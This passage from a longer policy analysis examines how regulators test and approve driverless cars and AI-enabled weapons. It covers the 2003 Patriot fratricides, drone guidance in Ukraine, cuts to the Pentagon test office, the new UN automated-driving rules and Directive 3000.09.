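A weapons programme's managers write the thresholds into a master plan before testing. Weapons therefore have a formal test with a pass mark, which American regulators still lack for driverless cars. But the pass mark is based on what the mission requires, and nobody has to show that it matches what a person could do.

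### When perception is learned

These methods worked well for most Air Force weapons for about 70 years, but the National Academies conclude that they fail for AI. Engineers have to keep retraining a learned function as conditions change, so development never clearly ends. For weapons that can kill, the academies want a short operational test, perhaps in simulation, before troops receive any substantial update. The academies expect most later updates to need less testing than early ones, though a small update can still introduce a serious fault.

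Software updates are harder to control in war. Car companies retrain their software centrally on recordings from their fleets, but a military unit near the front may have a poor connection or none. The academies suggest that such units may have to retrain and retest their models on the spot and send the changes to a central system later. Several versions of the same weapon, all different from the one that passed the operational test, could then be in use at once.

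Testers also have to know what to test against, which the summary of the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls a fundamental and persistent challenge. This is the same problem of a missing specification, but here the software's behaviour may keep changing after troops receive it.

In 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the academies that the office's proven test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equivalent to replace them. He also asked how much testing is enough. The office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, but official guidance was unlikely to settle that question.

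Tools for part of the testing have improved. One developer working on Project Maven cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours, using test images withheld from the model's makers. The academies found that such tools mostly check image recognition in isolation. They can't test how a wrong label affects the rest of the weapon.

Military testers usually work for a different organisation from the developers. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) find that this separation makes many test methods from machine-learning research inadequate for Pentagon programmes. For example, a government tester can't use a method that requires the training data if the contractor won't hand the data over.

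Counting hits and misses isn't enough either, as Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the Pentagon advisory institute IDA. They use the example of a Doppler radar, which finds targets by their movement. If it misses fast vehicles, something is broken and engineers can fix it. If it misses slow ones, they can lower the detection threshold, but the radar will then raise more false alarms. If it misses parked ones, there may be no fix, because some background objects look the same to the radar as the target.

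Engineers understand radar well enough to know which of these problems they have. Sparrow and colleagues point out that for many autonomous systems, no comparable theory predicts which tasks will be easy. They therefore want testers to record what a weapon perceived, what it concluded and why it chose its action. When trials are scarce, these records provide much more information from each one. They could also reveal a lucky success, such as a missile that hit the right truck after mistaking it for something else.

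### An enemy and an unknown war

The zero-failure rule applies only to conditions like those in the trial. A robotaxi company can make its trial resemble real use by testing where its customers will ride. Sparrow and colleagues argue that for autonomous systems in general, even without an adversary, nobody is likely to know how often each combination of circumstances will occur. Testers therefore can't draw a representative sample.

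Waymo's 271 million miles are a sample of the traffic its cars meet, so this is too pessimistic about cars. It is about right for weapons, because a defence ministry approving a missile may not know which country the next war will be in, let alone how many of the trucks there will be carrying refugees.

An enemy can also choose the conditions. Suppose testers try a target recogniser against ten kinds of camouflage, and it finds 99% of the tanks under nine of them and 59% under the tenth. The average is 95%, which would meet a 95% requirement. But once the enemy works out which camouflage is best, every tank will have it, and the recogniser will find 59%. A certifier who expects a competent opponent should therefore look at the worst result instead of the average, although even the worst result covers only the tricks the testers thought of.

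Deception also works on people, and armies used dummy tanks against them before neural networks existed. A fair comparison would show the same decoys to human crews. In 2023 the test office had specialist teams that attacked computer networks during trials, but none dedicated to attacking AI. Its official suggested keeping training data in reserve so that engineers could rebuild models after an attack on the existing data or on models already in use.

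Sparrow and colleagues also warn that weapons with the same design and training, like the cars in a driverless fleet, could all fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 5% chance of misidentifying its target on any given day. If the errors are independent, about 50 drones will make one each day, and almost always between 30 and 70. If the errors all come from one kind of light that occurs on one day in 20, all 1,000 drones will fail on that day and none will on the others. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but only the shared failure could lose a battle or hit 1,000 wrong targets in a morning.

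Sparrow and colleagues leave open the possibility of approval. Armed forces already accept explosives with a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million, which no affordable series of trials could demonstrate. They rely on analysis that combines all the available evidence into an argument. This works for explosives because their chemistry is well understood, whereas the behaviour of a machine-learning system in unfamiliar conditions is not.

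### Missiles, ranges and bystanders

A Tomahawk missile cost about $1 million in 2019, according to Cummings's essay in Technology and Society. At that price, the 299 flawless firings needed to show 99% reliability would cost $299 million.

Perception trials can be much cheaper than live firings, because testers can mount a seeker on an aircraft and fly it past targets repeatedly, though they still have to vary the light, weather and background. Live tests of small drones are also cheaper. If a drone costs $1,000, expending one on each of 299 test flights costs less than a third of the price of one Tomahawk. The shortage of live firings is therefore a much bigger obstacle for expensive missiles than for the weapons most likely to carry cheap target-recognition software.

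Test ranges are also tidier than battlefields. Cummings notes that a bus lying on its side is rare in traffic, but such sights are typical of war. Testers could easily add burnt and overturned vehicles to a range. Jamming is harder to reproduce because strong interference with radio and satellite navigation can disrupt civil aircraft nearby, so testers often have to limit it to certain hours or places, or simulate it.

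Civilians are the hardest part of a battlefield to reproduce. Testers can't send a live weapon towards people to see whether it fires. They can use dummies, as the Michigan researchers did with cars, or fly an unarmed sensor over volunteers. But volunteers follow a script, and a dummy doesn't run for cover or carry a spade that looks like a rifle. An unarmed sensor could also record many real civilians, in realistic proportions, in an ordinary town. But people shopping and driving to work behave differently from people fleeing an attack.

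### Fixed targets

Cummings thinks machines can still outperform pilots against buildings, bridges and other fixed, well-mapped targets. A pilot attacking a building is tired, busy and possibly under fire, while a Tomahawk missile can arrive within metres of its aim point from over 1,000 miles away. Planners have days or weeks to choose and check the target. Her standard requires the missile to identify and engage a legitimate target with better odds than a human, and she thinks it does so against fixed targets.

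The comparison is possible because the task is narrow. Testers can survey the aim point, fire the missile and measure how far from that point it lands, and they can do the same with a pilot's bomb. They don't need to define an enemy vehicle. Cummings adds that only a small percentage of targets are of this kind.

These weapons sometimes malfunction, so she goes too far in writing that they make mistakes only when a person enters the wrong data or picks the wrong target. In March 2003, several Tomahawks aimed at Iraq came down in Turkey and Saudi Arabia, and the United States suspended launches over both countries. Even an accurate weapon will hit the wrong place if the map is wrong, as happened in Belgrade.

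### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. Cummings describes the system as mainly automated and wrote in 2026 that most AI in weapons still consisted of rules. Engineers could therefore read the Patriot's classification logic. Patriot crews nevertheless shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

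On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria for that type were broad because they had to cover such missiles from around the world, not just the few that Iraq might have had. The Tornado's automatic identification signal was missing, probably because of a power failure. The equipment linking the battery to headquarters was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's own crew could not see the wider air picture.

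The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed. A person approved the launch but had few grounds to overrule the computer, given the short time, the lack of outside information and training that stressed quick reactions.

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. American investigators found that the system had again mistaken an aircraft for a missile, this time a ballistic one.

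In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the identification signals, the poor exchange of data between air-defence units, and a largely automatic operating routine under which crews learned to trust the software. The routine suited a heavy missile attack, but allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles.

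With so few enemy missiles and so many friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate was too high. The Patriots engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but those two made up 18% of their eleven targets. By the zero-failure rule, showing beforehand that the rate was no higher than this would have taken about 61,500 friendly sorties past Patriot batteries without a mistake. The error rate per sighting was lower still, because one sortie could pass several batteries. The task force put the possible number of sightings in the millions.

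Testing had nevertheless found the fault. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, later wrote that the system had repeatedly misclassified what it tracked in operational tests. The Army had not satisfactorily fixed the problem in software upgrades, and crews' training did not cover it. There were too few trials to estimate how often the system would shoot down an aircraft, but they showed that it could happen. Better test methods would not have corrected the Army's failure to act adequately on the results.

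### Drones in Ukraine

By the time of Russia's war in Ukraine, cheap drones had made machine guidance far more common. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* estimates that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties. This figure shows how much drones matter, but it doesn't measure how well they perform on their own, because people fly most of them.

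The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by video from its camera. As the drone descends towards a target, hills and buildings block the radio signal and jammers become more effective, so the pilot often loses the video in the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance is meant to keep the drone on course when that happens. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it.

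Following a patch is easier than recognising a tank, because a person has already chosen the target and the software doesn't have to identify it. The tracker can still drift onto something else, such as a shadow or the car next to the target. With target recognition, the software finds and labels vehicles or people itself. A drone that then attacked without anyone's approval would be a fully autonomous weapon. Companies and officials have described such attacks in Ukraine, but outsiders have rarely been able to check how much of the decision was automated.

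The best-known performance figures come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In March 2025 she reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a hit would take about 1.3 drones on average instead of nearly seven. But no one has published the records behind the figures, so outsiders can't check how many flights they cover, or whether the guided drones went to better crews or easier targets.

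The size of the improvement also depends on how well ordinary drones do, and accounts of that differ. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, reported that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a Ukrainian drone team, kept his own count, in which 43% of sorties hit the intended target, or 20–30% if he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming.

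| Success rate without guidance | Source of the figure | Improvement if guidance achieves 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | Bondar | 4 to 8 times |
| 20–40% | Watling and Reynolds | 2 to 4 times |
| 43% | Jajcay, flights actually launched | 1.7 times |

Guidance could well be valuable even at the bottom of that range. But the figures all measure whether a drone hit the object that someone chose, so hitting a civilian van counts as a success if someone chose it. A certifier would most need to know how often recognition software labels civilians or friendly troops as the enemy, and no one has published that rate from Ukraine or anywhere else in the war.

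### Can combat replace testing?

Combat exposes weapons to real jamming and an enemy trying to win, which test ranges lack. A unit can also fly more drones in a month than most test programmes fly in a year, so faults show up quickly, and developers can fix them within days. Cummings similarly argues that the most important failures of driverless cars appeared only on public roads. A country under invasion also has to compare a poorly tested drone with what it would otherwise use, which may be unguided artillery that scatters shells over a village.

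The outcome of a strike is hard to establish because the drone destroys its own camera on impact. A second drone may film the result, but smoke, distance and enemy fire often hide it. Ukraine rewards its units with points for strikes they can prove on video, which has created a large archive of hits. Units have no similar reason to upload misses, and even less reason to upload strikes on the wrong people, so a failure rate calculated from this archive would be far too low.

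The software and the enemy's jamming also change every few weeks, so results from spring flights may be poor evidence of how the version in use by autumn performs. Errors also harm people who never agreed to the trial. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi can sue, and the crash is recorded in a police report, but relatives of someone killed near the front may never learn that software was involved.

Combat could provide much better evidence if the software labelled targets but made no decisions. The National Academies note that some developers of driverless cars already record when the software and the driver disagree. Drone crews could similarly let a target recogniser label everything in the video while people make every decision. Its mistakes would hurt no one, and crews could collect the 5,900 encounters with friendly objects that the earlier example required. Investigators would still have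 to establish who was right in each disagreement, and the crew and the software could both be wrong when they agreed. Still, this would measure people and software on the same targets in combat before the software was allowed to choose any.

Evidence from combat use can support a later certificate if someone records failures as carefully as successes. It can't replace testing before deployment, because it comes too late for the first people exposed to the weapon.

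### The office that checks

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the Pentagon's operational tests. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failing its tests. It reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, so that the people buying a weapon aren't the only ones judging whether it works.

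On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that he said would remove redundant work and save over $300 million a year. According to DefenseScoop, his memo limited the office to 30 civilians, with at most one senior executive among them, and 15 military staff. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, gives the number of authorised civilian posts by area:

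| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other reports give higher starting figures. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites a GAO figure of 126 civilian posts before the order, of which 106 were filled, and CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported 118 civilian employees. Depending on the count, the 45 posts of January 2026 are half or about a third of the original number. By every count, the office lost most of its civilian staff and has since regained a few.

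The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so staff losses can't explain the whole drop. But the staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or had some in fields they didn't know. The order also ended the office's contract with IDA, which managed its test data, and staff lost access to those data for about two months.

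Weapons on the Pentagon's faster purchasing route get even less attention. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight to them. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 on that route. Its staff fear that the armed services could use the route to avoid operational tests. New autonomous weapons are natural candidates for the faster route because their makers want to update them quickly.

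GAO reports a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Such a shortfall would come to light only when the weapon failed in use. GAO does not report that any weapon has failed because of the cuts, as Hegseth's defenders can fairly point out, and it found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The Patriot also shows that someone must act on a fault once it is found. The office used to have senior deputies whose rank put them on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to GAO findings quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The reorganisation abolished those posts.

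On 30 July 2026 the office also restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to readers with a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine harmless facts into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. That concern has some merit, but it better justifies editing future reports than withdrawing old ones, which foreign governments have had years to copy. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put an archive of the reports online (POGO, 2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, have asked Hegseth to restore the reports, which the office is legally required to publish, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

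Secrecy harms safety. Cummings credits shared accident reports with solving the problems that autonomy brought to airliners in the 1990s, and observes that militaries don't share their AI failures. An army that hides a weakness in its recognition software from an enemy also hides it from allies who have bought the same software and from independent engineers who might fix it.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build autonomous systems and supply them across the armed forces. GAO had reported in June that the test office was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload. The version of the 2027 defence bill listed by Bill Sponsor includes a section on the office's deputy directors. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that congressional leaders were still negotiating the final version after Thanksgiving.

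## Approval by safety case, audit and senior review

No accepted test shows whether driverless cars and autonomous weapons perform as well as people, so most governments now rely on a written argument from the manufacturer or weapons programme that its machine is safe enough. For cars, this argument is called a safety case. Officials review the argument, examine the organisation that wrote it and sometimes run their own tests. At the Pentagon, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

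### A claim about low sun

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for each and an argument that connects them. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a study of low-speed automated vehicles by the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes the argument as an explanation of why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim of acceptable safety. It proposes two safety cases, one from the manufacturer about the vehicle and one from the operator about its deployment. If a shuttle moved from a business park to a town centre, the manufacturer's case could stay the same, but the operator's would need a new version.

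Suppose a robotaxi maker claims that its car will stop for a pedestrian even when a low sun has blinded the camera. The car also has a lidar, which in these conditions still detects a person in dark clothes 30 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 39 metres to stop from 45 mph, which is too far, but only 25 metres from 35 mph. The engineers therefore add a rule that the car slows to 35 mph whenever glare blinds its camera. The original claim now depends on three smaller ones:

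| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices that glare has blinded its camera | It noticed all 600 episodes in a set of recordings | Engineers chose episodes in which they could see the glare themselves |
| It then slows to 35 mph | Engineers checked the code against the written rule | A driver behind may not expect it |
| The lidar detects a person 30 metres away | 299 track runs with dummies under a low sun, no misses | Every dummy stood upright on a dry road |

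A reviewer can find a gap here without running a test. Slowing comfortably from 45 to 35 mph takes about two seconds, and for most of that time the car is still going too fast to stop within 30 metres. The maker would have to program the car to brake harder or to slow down before it turns into the sun, or explain why those two seconds don't matter.

The evidence is also limited, because 299 runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 1% under the zero-failure rule. A fleet that in a year met 1,000 pedestrians in the conditions tested could fail to detect ten of them. To claim that radar would detect most of those ten, the maker would need evidence that radar and lidar don't miss the same people.

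None of this compares the car with a human driver facing the same sun. To claim human-level performance, the maker would have to add results from human drivers on the same track, or some other measure of how well people cope with glare.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, one of two standards that shape most safety cases for driverless cars, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Its final version came out in 2022. Under the standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare, that expose a weakness in a sensor or an algorithm. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They address known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, then test the result. They look for unknown hazards by driving on roads and running varied simulations until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

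The manufacturer chooses and justifies its own criterion for acceptable risk, perhaps using accident statistics. Accounting for unknown hazards is harder, because engineers can't count scenarios that nobody has thought of. Before October 2023, Cruise had apparently not considered that a pedestrian could be trapped under a stopped car.

UL 4600, a standard for safety cases, was first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL. Koopman led the writing. The standard covers the whole product, including its maintenance and the people around it, and contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls that a safety case must address or justify leaving out. A good list might have prompted Uber's designers to plan for people crossing roads away from crosswalks. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and measurements in service that would reveal a false claim. But it prescribes no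 particular test and sets no pass mark for safe driving, so a company can follow it and still be wrong about how safely its car drives.

A newer international specification gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving. According to the British standards body BSI's page on it, *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, the specification covers systems that drive with or without a person ready to take over. It exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published, which seem to include the fleets with the longest road records.

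### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. The two sets share most of their technical content but have different legal effects, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
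|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | European Union, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect | Binding where a country applies it; members recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country may turn into law |
| Position in late 2026 | Not yet in force | Established on 24 June 2026 |

A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to Regulation 185, which can take effect only when that period ends. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, so no manufacturer could obtain an approval under it in 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules should take effect in about a month, which can't be right for Regulation 185.

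Both instruments set a human benchmark. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft's central principle is that a car's driving system may not pose an unreasonable risk and has to drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". The law now contains the comparison that Cummings wanted somebody to prove, but it lacks a fixed way to make that comparison.

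GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes the UN's working papers on vehicles, summarises a proposed explanation of this requirement in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The manufacturer explains how it determined what a competent and careful driver would do. It may use a model of a reference driver, rules of good behaviour or both, and the guidance doesn't treat any approach as better than another. One company could therefore measure its car against the fixed-threshold driver model, which sometimes crashes where real drivers don't, while another used a far stricter standard, and both could receive the same approval.

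The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closer to setting a number. They include tests, but because the systems are so complex, they also require documents from the manufacturer showing that the vehicles are free of unreasonable risk. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for market introduction. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 2.7 times as safe as American drivers were in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, showing that a vehicle meets the criterion would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. No manufacturer could do that much driving before its first sale, so it can only argue that its vehicles would meet the criterion.

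### Inside an approval

Under the UN rules, the authority first looks at the company. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, with procedures for finding hazards, deciding who is responsible for them and training staff, from the first design until the cars are retired. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a guide to the draft by the law firm Sidley, mentions periodic audits by independent people inside and outside the company. Guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs requires the authority to verify that the safety policy includes evidence of commitment to safety and ways of engaging staff in it.

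The Army's own trials showed that the Patriot missile system tended to misclassify aircraft, and the Army failed to fix the problem properly. An audit might catch that sort of failure, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a well-run company has built a car that can detect objects at dusk.

The manufacturer then submits its safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The authority can question whether a simulator is credible, ask for demonstrations and require more tests. Sidley notes that the draft has no quantitative performance requirements and quotes its rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

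Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have them choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, taking account of the claims in the safety case. An assessor who doubted the low-sun claim could put a crouching dummy on a wet track late in the afternoon. A few such tests can show that a claim is false, but not that it is true.

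The Commission proposed removing a reference to statistical methods from the guidance on how many times a manufacturer should test the car's fallback response, which is what the car does when it can't continue normally. Another proposal, however, would encourage manufacturers to calculate how many people they need for trials with human participants. If a car crashes during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, a proposal from the engineering society SAE would require an analysis of the cause and evidence that the manufacturer has dealt with any part the system played.

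Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by a Canadian law firm, adds that an approved car can't rely on software that modifies itself in real time as it learns. This rule at least keeps the system unchanged between updates, which testers of adaptive weapons can't count on.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars, report serious events and fit a recorder that stores safety data. Monitoring based on crashes alone would be slow, so the Commission has been looking for earlier signs of danger. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a study that used SHRP2, a set of recordings of American volunteers driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883).

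An indicator like this could warn an authority long before injuries accumulated. But if a car calculates the distance from its own perception, a pedestrian it never detected won't affect the figure. The authority would still need crash reports, and preferably recordings that a person or a different system has checked.

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Governments have agreed on a procedure for approving driverless cars, but it has no pass mark for human-level driving, so Cummings's claim holds in its narrowest form, at least for these instruments.

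### Gaps the drafters already know about

By the autumn the drafting group was working on a second phase, and its papers show that much is still unresolved. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, so an authority could be responsible for enforcing a rule without knowing how to check compliance.

The rules on remote human assistance are also unfinished, and the drafters had listed the subject for later work. A British paper for their October meeting distinguished between people who only watch the fleet or switch a system off, those who advise a car, and those who drive it. It suggested considering new requirements for what the car does when expected help doesn't arrive. The rule-makers are at least aware of Cummings's complaint that driverless cars are really human-assisted, but they adopted the rules before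 settling how to address it.

Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, which are single networks with no separate perception part to test. It noted that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. A safety case for such a system is also hard to break into smaller claims. In the low-sun example, the code might contain no rule about glare to check. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and amending the text later if necessary.

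The Netherlands suggested going further in the other direction, with a management system for AI that would cover training data, model development and changes. This would avoid special tests for AI and repeat approval of updated models. It would also leave the manufacturer to judge whether an update had made the car worse, which is hard to know, as the earlier calculation of the test miles needed for an update shows. I can still see why the proposal would appeal to an authority facing an update every month.

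The drafters submitted their guidance to the World Forum's November session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and a new series of workshops on applying the rules began in October. The basic definition of "other road user" was still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that an animal welfare group wanted the term to include animals, and that some experts asked in reply whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The draft does list animal behaviour among the things a car may meet. Because the group couldn't quickly agree on what counts as a road user, it was unlikely to write a complete specification of one.

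### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making the roads safer overall. In their work leading up to the Act, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales also considered two other benchmarks, the average driver and a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. Some of the people they consulted thought all three were too low, and the commissions discussed the need for a measurable standard.

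A vehicle will need technical approval and then a separate authorisation to drive itself. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots allowed from spring 2026. On that timetable, as of late 2026 Britain has a legal standard, but nobody has yet had to show in a full authorisation that a car meets it. Much will depend on the safety principles, which have to define "careful and competent" in terms an official can apply.

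In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no prior federal approval. Federal standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well the software drives, so no federal official has to examine a compliant car's driving before it goes on the road. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and demand a recall, as it can with any other defect. Some states, including California, require permits.

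The United States and China both voted for the global technical regulation in June. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members are expected to start incorporating such a regulation into their own law, or to notify the UN in writing if they can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text. Federal law requires US safety standards to be specific and objective, and an argument that a car is free of unreasonable risk is neither.

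This legal obstacle pushes the United States towards the kind of test that the rest of the world has decided to do without. Morrison's plan for behavioural tests with a clear result fits American law well, but in late 2026 it is still a plan. NHTSA is collecting comments from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027 for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behavioural competencies. Meanwhile, American manufacturers may write safety cases to any standard they choose, as Waymo does, and no federal rule requires them to show one to anyone.

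### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises the directive's requirements as of March 2026. The directive does not ban any weapon for being autonomous. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't necessarily have to approve each shot.

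Testers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask a person. It must be robust enough to make failures rare and limit their consequences. If its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, testers have to test it again.

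These requirements are sound, and the one about an adaptive enemy is better than anything in the rules for cars, though cars don't need it. But they don't specify an error rate or a number of trials, or require a comparison with human performance. A programme can satisfy the directive without anyone finding out whether the weapon identifies targets better or worse than the soldiers it would replace.

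Weapons that fall under the directive's senior review need two further approvals. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and a law passed for fiscal 2026 requires notice to Congress of any waiver.

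The 2023 text exempts from senior review certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against fast or massed attacks. A Patriot battery would probably qualify, even though the system's automatic classification contributed to the deaths of three allied airmen in 2003. The exemption makes sense for shooting down rockets, but it is harder to justify when friendly aircraft are flying in the same area.

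Senior officials can refuse to approve a weapon or ask for more evidence, which is a real safeguard, but they can't create the evidence themselves. If the testers bring them 59 clean firings and no trials with civilian vehicles, the officials have no better way than anyone else of working out how often the weapon would hit a bus. The director of operational testing sits on the working group that advises them, so the cuts to that office also affect this review.

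### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum is also meant to speed up military use of AI and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements.

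Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected a week later. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) quotes the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and its interest in adapting commercial and open-source AI. He doubts that 90 days are enough to work out how changes might increase the risk to American troops. He argues that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an allied government might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces.

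He also thinks an enemy who understood how a hastily fielded weapon recognises its targets could trick it into attacking civilians in an allied country, in order to break up the alliance. A test that measures the average error rate would not reveal this weakness, because the enemy needs only one error in the right place. Gallego asked what the Pentagon was doing about this risk, and whether the group developing its autonomous weapons had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

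The case for rewriting the directive has some merit. More than ten years passed between its first version and the 2023 one, and a yearly review suits a technology that changes this fast. Faster approval may also save soldiers who would otherwise fight with worse weapons. The quoted aim does not require less testing, though whoever rewrites the directive will largely decide what counts as "unnecessary".

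The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. By law, Hegseth has to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and give reasons, but this may not make the new text public. The most important part to check in any new version is the rule about retesting after changes. If drone software changes every few weeks, as it does in Ukraine, full retests would either delay each update or become a formality. A new version could solve this with short tests that concentrate on whatever the update might have broken, or it could drop the retesting requirement.

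### Legal review and the talks in Geneva

Most countries have no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but many have a duty to review weapons for legality. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, requires a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

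Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask, among other things, whether a commander can direct it at a specific military target. This is fairly easy to answer for a rifle or a guided bomb. For a missile that recognises trucks, the answer depends on how often it confuses an army truck with a school bus in different weather and with different numbers of buses nearby. The lawyers need those error rates from the testers, but the law sets no acceptable rate and doesn't require human-level recognition. Soldiers must take feasible precautions, but no treaty specifies how accurately they have to identify a truck.

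Each state also reviews its own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I sets no procedure for these reviews, and states don't have to publish the results. Only a minority of the protocol's members are known to carry them out systematically. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a review stopped a bad weapon or approved one based only on the contractor's presentation.

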